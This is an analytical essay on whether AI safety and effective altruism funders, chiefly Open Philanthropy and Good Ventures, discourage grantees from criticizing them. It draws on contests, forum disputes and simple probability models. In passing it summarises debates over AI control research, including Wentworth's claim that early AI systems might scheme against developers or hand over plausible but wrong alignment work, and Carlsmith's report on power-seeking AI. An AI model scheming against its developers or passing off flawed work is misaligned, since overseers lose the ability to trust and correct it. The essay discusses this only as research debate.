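When Open Philanthropy announced the contest winners, it also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) estimated the risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

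Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. That challenge came mainly from the superforecasters. Judges at the bottom of the contest panel's range put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if AGI came by 2070. If such a judge also gave AGI an even chance of coming by then, the implied risk would be 2.5%, more than six times the superforecasters' figure but slightly below the experts'. The comparison is loose because the judges' question also covered catastrophes short of extinction and set no deadline for them.

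The $75,000 prize was small compared with the institute's other funding from Open Philanthropy. In December 2022, two months after the forecasting ended in October, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research, or about $2.1 million a year. It had not funded the tournament specifically. The institute received the prize after it published a report that made AI risk look small.

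Of all these payments, the ones to the institute come closest to the evidence a worried grantee would want. The institute depended on Open Philanthropy for a lot of money, published a report that undercut Open Philanthropy's reasons for its AI grants, and suffered no visible penalty. Outsiders can also check this case more easily than Muehlhauser's claim about hundreds of dissenting grantees. But the report described what forecasters believed and did not accuse Open Philanthropy of wasting money or treating anyone badly. A funder that wants good forecasts has a reason to support such research whatever the results.

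Open Philanthropy had also asked outsiders to review its own AI research. In 2021 it published reviews of a report by Joe Carlsmith, then on its staff, about the risk that AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's estimate of the risk was far too low, while the philosopher David Thorstad thought the risk was negligible. But Open Philanthropy had asked these reviewers for their objections, so the reviews do not show how it would have responded to unsolicited criticism.

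### Which criticism the organizers wanted

Many complaints about the contests concerned the kind of criticism the organizers wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered the 2022 contest with an attack on the contest itself, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He argued that the organizers wanted criticism of effective altruism's tactics and, for the most part, its strategy, but took its basic framework as given. He listed 21 assumptions he thought they would not question, including utilitarianism, distributing money through grant applications, and the importance of the movement's reputation.

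Mowshowitz relied more on the tone of the rules than on their literal meaning, and he admitted that a literal reader could object. One of his better examples was the organizers' preference for constructive criticism that recommended a realistic action. Telling people not to report a problem unless they have a solution is a familiar way to stop them from reporting problems. The organizers also said that just pointing out a mistake was fine, but Mowshowitz did not believe they would treat it that way.

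The judges gave him $1,000, although many of them disagreed with his claims. They also rewarded some attacks on the assumptions he had listed. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new approach to population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist. Gloor rejected the idea that morality starts from one objective ranking of outcomes, which many utilitarian arguments in the movement depend on. Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for an essay that described "EA judo", in which effective altruists treat any sound criticism as a way to improve effective altruism rather than a reason to doubt it. The judges were at least willing to reward this argument, which critics could use against the contest's organizers.

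The dispute continued in 2025, when *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* (Vandaele 2025) introduced an essay by Bob Jacobs, who had once been closely involved in the movement. Jacobs granted that the prizes looked at first like strong evidence that effective altruism rewards critics, but thought the list of winners and losers complicated the picture. A commenter named Yarrow then went through the organizers' summaries and found that only four of the 31 winning entries criticized effective altruism itself. Yarrow counted only criticism that might make a member think less of the movement or even leave it.

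Those four entries won $12,000, a tenth of the money. But Yarrow's strict definition excludes Gloor on ethics, Lin on AI forecasts and Sempere on Open Philanthropy's grants. The definition is reasonable for measuring whether the contest threatened people's commitment to the movement, but it leaves out the entry most relevant to whether people dare to criticize funders, Sempere's criticism that the largest funder had misspent $200 million.

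Scott Alexander drew a similar contrast in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), arguing that the narrower kind of criticism is often more threatening. He distinguished paradigmatic criticism, which targets a movement's whole outlook, from specific criticism, which targets a particular decision or programme. He compared a critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants with a complaint that effective altruists think too much in terms of individuals. He could not have guessed the critique's conclusion before reading it, and he could name people who would gain or lose status from it and would push back. He could think of nobody whom the complaint would upset in that way.

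Alexander thought a movement usually learns that its outlook is wrong by collecting specific failures until they add up to something larger, though he did not claim that broad criticism is worthless. One writer whose broad criticism he had discussed objected that specialists often have particular failures in mind but state them broadly because a general audience does not know the history, and Alexander agreed.

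Specific criticism is riskier for a grantee to publish, because it can embarrass the officer who approved a grant. The AI Worldviews essays fall between the two kinds. If the winners were right, the funder had spent large sums on a problem smaller than it believed, but many people shared that mistake, so no single officer had to answer for it. Claire Zabel (2022), who worked at Open Philanthropy, posted long extracts from Alexander's essay to the Effective Altruism Forum and noted that it discussed a critique of her employer. She was acting in a personal capacity, but staff who expected punishment for spreading such critiques would have been very unlikely to do this.

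In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, Alexander responded to a reader who compared the contest to a Catholic Church competition for essays on the Church's sins, in which cardinals judge the entries by the teachings of Jesus. Alexander gave the example of a new pastor who asks for criticism, hoping to hear that he speaks too softly or that the church picnic ran out of food. If someone tells him there is no God, the pastor may fairly say that he wanted a different kind of criticism, provided that he made this clear and has already thought about whether God exists.

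This is a good defence of asking for limited advice, but the analogy leaves out the parishioner who accepts the religion and thinks the pastor has misspent the collection. The pastor may like her complaint less than the atheist's. An Effective Altruism Forum user described something similar from experience, writing that people there were open to intellectual discussion, for instance about a faulty formula, but less open to practical criticism or criticism of specific individuals.

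Thorstad also criticized the choice of judges for the 2023 contest. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally held strong and niche views about AI, and that a panel more representative of the field would make the results more credible. Schukraft replied that groupthink worried him too. He expected most entrants to share the staff's basic worldview and worried that the judges would miss an excellent point from someone with a radically different one. He said Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges, but it wanted the essays to change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. He was also working on a project with people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk.

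Thorstad answered that an argument Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the same as a compelling argument. He said a foundation offering a scientific prize ordinarily puts at most one or two of its own people on the panel and allows at least six months for original research. Open Philanthropy allowed less than three months between the announcement and the deadline, though it also accepted earlier work.

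Thorstad had the better argument if the aim was to find out the truth about AI. Using staff as judges has one advantage as evidence of tolerance, because the people who chose to reward the essays worked for the organization whose views the essays attacked. With outside judges, Open Philanthropy would only have kept a promise to pay whoever they picked. But staff could quietly pass over an essay that embarrassed them, and outsiders cannot check every such essay because Open Philanthropy did not require entrants to publish.

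### How much a prize changes for a grantee

The average payout per entry was about $350 in the 2022 contest ($120,000/341) and about $1,670 in the 2023 contest ($225,000/135), both far less than a grant that pays someone's salary. The researcher in the earlier example had $100,000 at stake and stood to gain $2,000 from publishing. Adding the average payout to that gain raises the highest risk of retaliation she would accept from 2% to about 2.4% in the first contest and 3.7% in the second, so she would still stay silent if she thought the risk was 5%.

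A strong writer would expect to win more than the average entrant. The researcher's expected loss is $5,000, so she needs another $3,000 of benefit to make publishing worthwhile, which is the expected value of a 6% chance at a $50,000 prize. Only two of the 135 entries, or 1.5%, won that much, so she would have to think she was about four times as likely as the average entrant to win it.

The invitation to criticize may matter more than the prize money. A funder would look absurd if it asked for essays against its view of AI and then punished people for writing them. Suppose this lowers the researcher's estimate of the risk from 5% to 1%. Her expected loss is then $1,000, less than the $2,000 that publishing is worth to her, so she would enter even without a prize. One entrant in the 2022 contest said they had not expected to win money but probably would not have written the piece without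 the deadline.

An invitation to criticise protects only the criticism that the funder invited. A funder that runs a contest chooses the subject, the timing and the judges, and it gets credit for being open-minded even if it changes nothing. A grantee who publishes evidence that a programme officer misled her takes those choices away. She may also publish at an awkward time, such as just before the funder approaches a new donor. Staff who would willingly pay $50,000 for a good essay on interest rates might resent her for years.

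Grantees would therefore learn more from how the funder treated her than from the contest. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her funder punishes people for uninvited criticism. She guesses that 30% of tolerant funders would hold a contest about AI forecasts, and that 20% of punishing funders would too. If her funder holds one, the likelihood ratio is 20/30, so her odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.17, a probability of about 14%. Under the invented numbers used earlier, the contest is better evidence of tolerance than a public welcome, which lowered her estimate to 17%, but much weaker than the renewal of a well-known critic's grant, which lowered it to 2%.

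### The entry about Bankman-Fried

At least one entry in the 2022 contest criticized the source of the prize money. The essay argued that depending on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried gave effective altruists a reason to adopt opinions that suited those donors. It also claimed that 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the movement, had a conflict of interest whenever it wrote about him or his business. The essay did not win a prize, but one judge included it in a personal list of entries worth highlighting, while disagreeing with some of its claims.

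FTX collapsed a few weeks after the judges announced the results, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. A commenter on *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* wrote that the contest had done nothing to stop the disaster, and that the judges had given the top prizes to long, tidy essays with incremental suggestions and ignored the one person who pointed towards the real problem.

About 91% of the entries won nothing, so this essay's failure to win is hardly evidence that the judges were protecting their donor. The essay was about conflicts of interest, and a prize for it would not have uncovered a fraud that professional investors had missed.

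The rules of the contest are more troubling than this one result. Vaintrob and colleagues cautioned entrants against criticizing a specific person's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking that person first. They suggested taking complaints unsuitable for publication to the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. They wanted to avoid personal attacks, as most organizers of a public contest would. But when one man supplies much of a movement's money, the rules discourage people from asking how he made it, and that question would have been worth far more than the prizes.

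People were still free to ask the question elsewhere. In the comments under the results, a reader said the really interesting entry would have been about the movement's lack of curiosity over the source of Bankman-Fried's wealth, and asked whether any of it came from scams or money laundering in the cryptocurrency markets. Someone replied with a link to the essay, which had not won a prize.

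## Whether critics have lost funding

The contests paid for criticism that the funders had requested. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021, without being invited to. The paper argued that the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer and Kemp said colleagues had tried to stop the paper for fear of losing funding.

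### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

In a forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that this was its 28th version and that about 20 or more people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had chosen around half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued with the paper on its merits, while others dismissed it, saying the effective altruism community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. Cremer said the people who dismissed it then tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending important funders.

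People, many of them senior scholars, privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified, but argued that a field working under such a chilling effect was neither free nor fair.

Other people thanked the authors privately for writing what they would not have dared to, and some who agreed with the paper asked not to be named. This suggests that the fear went beyond a few senior scholars, but it may not all have been about money. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and even a researcher with a secure salary might stay silent to avoid such losses.

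William MacAskill replied that it pained him that the authors had to worry about funding. He offered to fund or otherwise help people who wanted to write in-depth criticism of effective altruism or longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. He was speaking only for himself, so the senior scholars could learn little about Open Philanthropy from his offer.

A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy thought the scholars' fears were unwarranted. They had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, attended two of the movement's leadership meetings, and heard many private conversations between its leaders and large funders. They could not imagine the people they knew reading a solid critique and deciding to defund its authors.

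The commenter also pointed to the grant records. One author worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre with dozens of researchers and steady grants from Open Philanthropy. The commenter found it inconceivable that the funder would cut off the institute over one paper. That is probably right, but a funder can punish an author without cutting off her institute, such as by turning down her next individual application. The grants also came before the paper, so they could not show how Open Philanthropy would react to it.

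The other author worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database. The commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy could not cut funding it did not provide. It could still have refused to fund the centre, and the commenter did not know why the centre had received nothing. If Open Philanthropy disliked the centre's ideas, that would be selection, and it would have started before the paper appeared.

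The commenter added that Open Philanthropy had funded dozens of AI organizations through its other grants. The commenter assumed that these organizations employed hundreds of scholars, and that some of them must already have written things that went against Open Philanthropy's agenda when it made the grants. This was a reasonable guess, and Muehlhauser later made a similar claim about people Open Philanthropy had funded.

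The commenter had also spent a lot of time looking for a "smoking gun" and found none. Accusations never seemed to come with names or documents. They gave the example of a critic who claimed to have spent months gathering reports of censorship from across the movement. The part of the resulting article about cancellation contained only one incident, a moderator's deletion of a Facebook post in 2013.

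Given their contacts, the commenter would probably have heard if leaders had openly discussed defunding a critic, but would have been less likely to hear about a programme officer who quietly decided not to pursue a proposal. The commenter admitted to being more trusting than most people and accepted that appalling things could be happening out of sight. They also thought other writers had made good points about centralized funding and bad incentives.

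### Fear among senior researchers

Cremer called this a great comment and agreed that she had not seen enough evidence to justify the senior scholars' reaction. She and Kemp had asked the scholars why they expected Open Philanthropy to refuse funding over some critical papers, and found none of their arguments convincing. Her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

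But she did not want people to discuss only whether Open Philanthropy would cut funding in response to criticism. Some effective altruists who influenced junior researchers' funding and jobs had believed it would, and had acted on that belief. She wrote that Open Philanthropy might behave perfectly well while researchers lower in the funding hierarchy did harm by acting as if it would not, and she asked how to prevent this.

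Cremer also asked readers not to focus on the two authors' institutes, because she thought the problem had more to do with individuals at various levels of the movement. She and Kemp kept those people's names private out of respect, and because she was more interested in the community's role, which people could change.

She added that all the reviewers the authors had approached gave critical feedback, which the authors used or answered without taking offence. But she said the only people who called the paper unrigorous, or not "loving enough", were effective altruists whom it had upset. She suspected they were really reacting as friends and community members, and was not surprised that mixing power, community and research could bias scholarship.

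Cremer thus conceded that she had no good evidence that Open Philanthropy punished critics. Her concession is credible because she had just been through a miserable dispute about its money and had good reason to blame it. She still maintained that fear of Open Philanthropy was doing harm, whether or not the fear was justified.

Even if a funder never punishes critics, a junior researcher may have good reason to fear senior scholars who believe it does. Suppose 30% of institute directors hold this mistaken belief, and a third of those would pass over a junior researcher who criticized the funder. Her risk is then 10% (0.3 × 1/3), well above the 2% threshold in the earlier example. The funder can reduce this risk only by convincing the directors that it doesn't punish critics. Its grants database would not show the harm, because the junior researcher might never get far enough to apply.

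Cremer's account of these senior people is hard to check because she withheld their names, and it concerns a single paper, which came out anyway. People may also mention a funder's displeasure when their real objection is something else. Another commenter imagined a research director who thinks a new employee's paper has little value but warns that it will endanger funding, to avoid making a lifelong enemy. The commenter admitted to knowing little about the field and gave no evidence that anything like this had happened to Cremer and Kemp. Someone else called the story a thinly veiled character assassination. Still, a director could plausibly use the funder as an excuse, and reports like Cremer's would then exaggerate how many senior people are afraid.

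### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Habryka's organization, Lightcone, is a more plausible example of a critic that lost money. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced it was leaving a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the affected grantees' work.

Alexander Berger shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) and apologized to those grantees for the surprise. He called the heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophic risks. His only example of work that Good Ventures would not fund was research on whether digital minds could matter morally. A commenter added wild animal welfare and all invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp.

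Habryka wrote in the comments that Lightcone could apparently no longer get Open Philanthropy grants either, although it worked on AI safety, which was still a priority. He called the new policy a "blacklist" of certain methods, associations and conclusions. He also said there that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' grants as a whole were quite bad for the world. He wrote this after losing the funding, so it cannot have caused the loss, though Moskovitz already knew that Habryka disliked his giving.

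Moskovitz gave other reasons for the decision. He said he had first tried to deal with the problem more selectively, but could not tell when making a grant whether he would later regret it. He could not know every grantee, did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on it, and felt responsible for what people did with his money. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it seemed to do good on average.

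Moskovitz thought rationalists made room for fringe opinions because they tended to judge an idea separately from its author's other beliefs. He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform used by someone he loathed.

If this account is right, Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone partly because of the opinions its community tolerated, which is different from retaliating for criticism. Even Habryka, who could have accused Moskovitz of punishing a critic, instead accused him of blacklisting associations and conclusions. Good Ventures also stopped funding work on shrimp, which is hard to explain as punishment for criticism.

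An organizer who wants to invite a controversial speaker to a conference has good reason to worry about losing Good Ventures' money, and may leave the speaker out. This would be a real chilling effect, but it concerns speech that embarrasses a donor or offends his values, so it is only indirect evidence about criticism of funders.

Lightcone had lost some support before the withdrawal. Habryka wrote that around 14 months earlier, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy had told him it would not fund any of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. The rejected work included Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to help donors other than Tallinn give to important causes. He conceded that Open Philanthropy could reasonably have left this to Tallinn, but said its staff had also discouraged him from working on it. Moskovitz was sorry to hear this because he also wanted more funders. If Habryka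 is right, Open Philanthropy helped keep grantees dependent on it without meaning to frighten anyone.

In the same thread, Moskovitz wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He was talking about the people who worked at Open Philanthropy, though out of context the line looks like an admission that grantees were afraid to criticize him. He had just told Habryka that staff held a range of opinions, that many agreed with Habryka, and that as far as he knew nobody had been fired over it. He then accepted Habryka's reading of their feelings because he did not work from the office and trusted Habryka to know better. He said he had not intended the effect and would try to reduce it.

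The admission deserves some weight, but Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's impression of the staff. He also did not say what they were afraid to say or do. Nervous staff might stop bringing him unusual proposals, which would fit Habryka's guess that someone can lose a grant by criticizing the donor. Berger agreed that the new limits would stop staff from making a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants through Open Philanthropy, though he would not commit to calling the change huge.

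Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. According to an update of October 1, 2025, it would again consider digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas. It would judge most of these proposals case by case, and Open Philanthropy hoped to develop clearer criteria over time. Until then, applicants would still have to guess what Good Ventures would accept. The update did not mention Lightcone or the rationalist community.

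### A grant and two sets of guidelines

A funder can also influence what people say by reaching an agreement with them about it before giving them money. Knutsson (2019), a philosophy PhD student in Stockholm, asked whether Open Philanthropy had done this when it gave $1 million to the Effective Altruism Foundation in July 2019. The foundation mainly studied how conflicts involving advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, so the case concerns AI safety as well as effective altruism.

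That month, one of the foundation's directors showed Knutsson two unpublished sets of guidelines on how to write about the long-term future. One was by Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. The other, by the foundation's managers, discouraged authors from promoting the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good. It covered personal blogs and scholarly publications, and Knutsson understood it to bind anyone the foundation employed or funded.

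Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the foundation's guidelines. He also reported hearing, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. The director, Stefan Torges, asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper arguing against moral views similar to Beckstead's, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him.

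Knutsson did not claim conclusive proof of everything he found suspicious, and he did not accuse the foundation's managers of malice. In October and November 2019, he asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. By his account, it replied twice that it had nothing to add beyond its web page about the grant. He put similar questions to Torges, who first said that he could not share more and then that the foundation was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson.

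The Effective Altruism Foundation gave a fuller public answer that December, in its plans for 2020. It confirmed that it had worked with Beckstead on the guidelines, and it published them, writing that it should have done so sooner. It said it wanted to ensure that people who came to prioritize suffering because of its writing also shared its commitment against violence. It also expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in its field, and mentioned Open Philanthropy's grant in that context. Knutsson had already argued that fear of violence could not be the whole explanation, because Beckstead and others who endorsed his guidelines promoted moral theories that critics also accuse of justifying killing.

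Beckstead's guidelines asked other authors to give more attention to risks of extreme suffering, so each side gave something. A commenter on the foundation's plans thought the trade looked uneven, because the foundation's side had to undermine its own moral views in exchange for grant money and mentions of dangers that the other side should have cared about anyway. The foundation replied that both documents made fairly similar requests, that most feedback had been positive, and that it might abandon the guidelines if they worked badly.

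The foundation evidently thought the guidelines would help it attract money, but this does not prove that Open Philanthropy demanded them. A funder may simply prefer to support organizations that cooperate with others in the field. Open Philanthropy's refusal to answer Knutsson fits either explanation, since a funder might refuse to discuss any grant with outsiders.

Nobody in this episode is known to have lost a grant for criticizing Open Philanthropy. Knutsson asked the foundation to remove him from its research website, and he was employed by Stockholm University. He published his accusations under his own name, though he thought they might harm his academic career and understood why few others would speak. The guidelines also concerned the value of the future, not the funder's conduct. Even so, his evidence of a link between funding and speech is unusually specific, because the documents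 exist and the foundation confirmed much of his account. A search for punished critics would miss a case like this, because grantees who follow such guidelines give the funder no reason to punish them.

### How much the missing cases prove

None of these disputes produced a grantee whom a funder had demonstrably punished for criticizing it. How much this proves depends on how many critics there were and how likely outsiders would have been to notice. Suppose that n critics each face retaliation with probability r, and that outsiders detect each act of retaliation with probability d. The chance that any one critic becomes a known case is r × d. If the critics' fates are independent, the chance of seeing no case at all is

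(1 − rd)^n

This example assumes 20 critics and a 30% chance that outsiders detect any given case of retaliation. If the funder retaliated against one critic in ten, outsiders would see no case 54% of the time (0.97^20). If it retaliated against three in ten, they would see none 15% of the time (0.91^20). The table gives the chance of seeing no case among 20 critics for other values. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

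| Chance of detection (d) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 54% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 2% | 0.1% |

The absence of known cases is therefore decent evidence against frequent retaliation, unless retaliation is very hard to detect. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the funder never retaliates, retaliates against a tenth of its critics, or retaliates against three-tenths of them. If each case of retaliation has a 30% chance of becoming known (d = 0.3), then seeing no case among 20 critics should change these probabilities to about 59%, 32% and 9%. Frequent retaliation is now much less likely, but occasional retaliation is almost as likely as before.

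The researcher with the 2% threshold needs much stronger evidence. With the same chance of detection, 32 critics without a known case would be enough to make a 30% rate of retaliation implausible, because at that rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no known cases. Ruling out a 10% rate by the same standard would take 99 critics, and ruling out a 2% rate would take about 500. AI safety may not have 500 grantees who have publicly criticized their main funder, so the lack of known cases cannot show that her fear is unreasonable.

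If Good Ventures dropped Lightcone because Habryka had criticized it, the claim that funders never retaliate is false. But one case would not show that retaliation is common. With 20 critics and the same chance of detection, outsiders would see at least one case 46% of the time if the rate of retaliation were 10%, and 85% of the time if it were 30%. Seeing at least one case therefore favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of less than two.

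It is also easy to overcount the critics, because n should include only those who depended on the funder or were seeking its support. A tenured professor who attacks Open Philanthropy and keeps her salary is not evidence of how it treats people who need its money. If only eight of the 20 critics needed its money, the chance of seeing no case at a 30% rate of retaliation rises from 15% to 47%. Those eight may also have spoken because they had unusually good reason to feel safe, perhaps because a programme officer already admired their work. People who stayed silent might have faced a higher risk, which cannot be estimated from what happened to those who spoke.

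## Open disagreement among funded researchers

If fear of funders were a main reason for silence in AI safety, people living on a funder's grants would say little against its strategy, and much less than people with other income. Testing this requires knowing what researchers have published and who was paying each critic at the time.

### Criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum

Users of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum tag posts by subject. The page for the tag *Criticism of effective altruism* lists about 484 posts, the newest from April 19, 2026. Bob Jacobs put the number at 490 in an essay a year earlier. People added posts during that year, so others must have lost the tag or disappeared, unless one of the counts is slightly off.

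This EA Forum tag, which has 484 posts, is for criticism of ideas. The forum has separate tags for criticism of causes, organizations and particular pieces of work, so the site has much more criticism than these 484 posts. The *Criticism of effective altruist causes* page, for example, includes a June 2026 attack on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. But the 484 posts go back to 2013 and cover every cause. Only about 20 of those from 2024 or later are about AI, judging by their titles.

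Criticism of ideas is common, and some of it comes from funders. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most popular posts on the list. It warned that trying to maximize the good one does is dangerous. Criticism of organizations is also common and can be harsh. The EA Forum's *Criticism of effective altruist organizations* page includes a post arguing that the mental health charity StrongMinds did not yet deserve a top rating.

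Judging by titles, about ten of the 484 posts (2%) criticize a funder, its grants or the way grantmaking works. That looks low, but nobody knows what the share would be if everyone felt safe criticizing funders, and some critics may have used the organizations tag instead. The table compares posts aimed at different targets, including one from the EA Forum's *Criticism of work in effective altruism* page. Points are roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

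| Target | Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Nuño Sempere's doubts about AI risk | January 2023 | 438 | 116 |
| Research strategy | Michael Dickens on how the world is approaching AI alignment | March 2026 | 74 | 9 |
| AI company | Anthropic's candour about its links to effective altruism | March 2025 | 317 | 89 |
| Charity | StrongMinds's rating | December 2022 | 337 | 129 |
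| Funder, outside AI | Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants | June 2022 | 308 | 97 |
| Funder, outside AI | Open Philanthropy's neglect of animal welfare | November 2023 | 538 | 128 |
| Funder, on AI | What Open Philanthropy should improve | February 2023 | 85 | 8 |

People criticized Open Philanthropy publicly. Two of the most discussed posts in the table, both by named authors, argued that it was misspending money. But neither was about AI, and the post that did criticize its AI grants drew only eight comments.

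That post, *Criticism Thread*, invited people to criticize Open Philanthropy. Its anonymous author complained that many of the best-funded groups working on technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for getting money. The author suggested letting a large pool of people make grants independently and having Open Philanthropy publish how much money went to organizations whose leaders had intimate relationships with its grantmakers.

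One reply pointed out that the list of organizations was incomplete and gave Open Philanthropy's public figures for 2021 and 2022. Another, from someone who had spent time in Berkeley, explained that people in AI safety move there to be near one another and end up sharing offices, friends and parties with the grantmakers. A ban on grants to organizations with such ties would leave many grantmakers unable to date anyone they knew. The writer also suspected that a larger pool of grantmakers would consist mostly of people who already received grants.

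Fear could explain why so few people joined in on *Criticism Thread*, but open invitations to complain may simply attract few replies. Five days earlier, another user had asked what the effective altruism movement as a whole "sucks at". That question threatened no particular funder, and it received only two comments.

*Criticism Thread* gives little support to the idea that criticism becomes rarer the closer its target is to the funder. Votes on the forum are anonymous, so frightened readers might upvote criticism of a funder without commenting, and the thread got about 11 points per comment. But Haydn Belfield's prize-winning essay on imagined arms races had about the same ratio, with 494 points and 47 comments, and no funder had reason to resent it. The scarcity of comparable posts is better evidence for the idea.

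### Who opposes whom on AI safety strategy

Much of the argument about AI safety takes place outside the forum's criticism tags. Four disputes from 2024 to 2026 show how openly people in the field disagree and who was funding them at the time.

One disagreement was over AI control, meaning methods that would stop an AI system from causing serious harm even if it were trying to. Control is the main research programme of Redwood Research, a prominent organisation that gets its money from Coefficient Giving. In January 2025 John Wentworth published *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He argued that control is aimed mainly at early AI systems that deliberately scheme against their developers, and that disaster is more likely to come another way. He expected developers to ask early systems for help with alignment, get work that looked right but was wrong, and rely on it when building something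 far more powerful. Wentworth's own funding came from elsewhere, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund until October 2026.

Another dispute was about how to talk about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says, "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies." He contrasted this with the milder warnings common among effective altruists, and seemed to think they softened their message largely because of what one can say in polite company. That would also be a chilling effect, but one caused by fear of embarrassment rather than fear of losing a grant. His institute had once received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy but no longer depended on it.

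Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, answering in a personal capacity, wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He became more agnostic once he took other people's views into account. He thought he disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how confident anyone could be about technology that does not yet exist.

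Muehlhauser also said that people who shared Yudkowsky's view should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, for instance on chip export controls and the European Union's code of practice for AI, then still a draft. A grantee could reasonably conclude that this staff member would not mind alarming public statements about AI.

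Matthew Barnett went further than either of them and questioned whether slowing AI down was a good idea. He had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded heavily, and in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In January 2026, when he worked at a company and did not need grants from AI safety funders, he published *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Longtermists often argue that the future could contain so many lives that even a slight reduction in extinction risk is worth a long delay in AI. Most AI safety funders accept some version of this argument, so Barnett was opposing one of the main reasons for their grants.

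The last of the four disputes was about the funder's own policy grants. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding, argued that the foundation's reluctance to support right-of-centre groups discouraged people from founding them. Muehlhauser, who thought good projects were scarcer than money, said millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work. Habryka countered that Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do it, partly because of Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' choices. He knew of one or two funded projects where he thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful on balance.

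Muehlhauser asked Habryka to send such people to his team's call for proposals. He guessed that Habryka was thinking of projects the team had judged weak even though it wanted more right-of-centre work, and he thought this reflected well on the team. Neither man named the projects, so other readers could not tell who was right.

In all four disputes, people argued under their own names about fundamental questions, so it would be hard to claim that AI safety has no open debate about strategy. But none of the four challengers appears to have depended directly on Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving at the time. Grantees' fear of challenging their funder could explain this, but so could the funder selecting researchers who already agree with it, or critics choosing to work elsewhere because they think its strategy is mistaken. Four well-known disputes also can't show how often dependent researchers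 speak up, both because the sample is small and because grantees who disagree quietly in technical papers attract less attention than Yudkowsky or Habryka.

### Criticism of AI companies by grantees

Muehlhauser's list of staff and grantees who had criticized AI companies bears more directly on people who took Open Philanthropy's money. He posted it because some people doubted that such criticism was common. He called it a convenience sample, meaning that a colleague had gathered whatever examples were easy to find.

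Besides the two Future Perfect journalists listed by mistake, Habryka questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center. He remembered the centre avoiding Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and might do so again. Habryka accepted that the centre had received a grant in 2022. So even when people agree on the facts, it can be unclear who counts as a grantee. Someone whose employer received a grant three years ago has less to lose than someone waiting for a renewal.

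Even without errors, the list could not show how common such criticism is. Suppose it names 20 critics among 400 staff and grantees. The rate is 5% if the colleague found every critic, but 50% if 200 people had criticized the companies and the colleague stopped after 20.

To estimate what share of grantees have criticized an AI company, someone would have to choose grantees at random and read what each had written. If 15 out of 50 had criticized one, the estimate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

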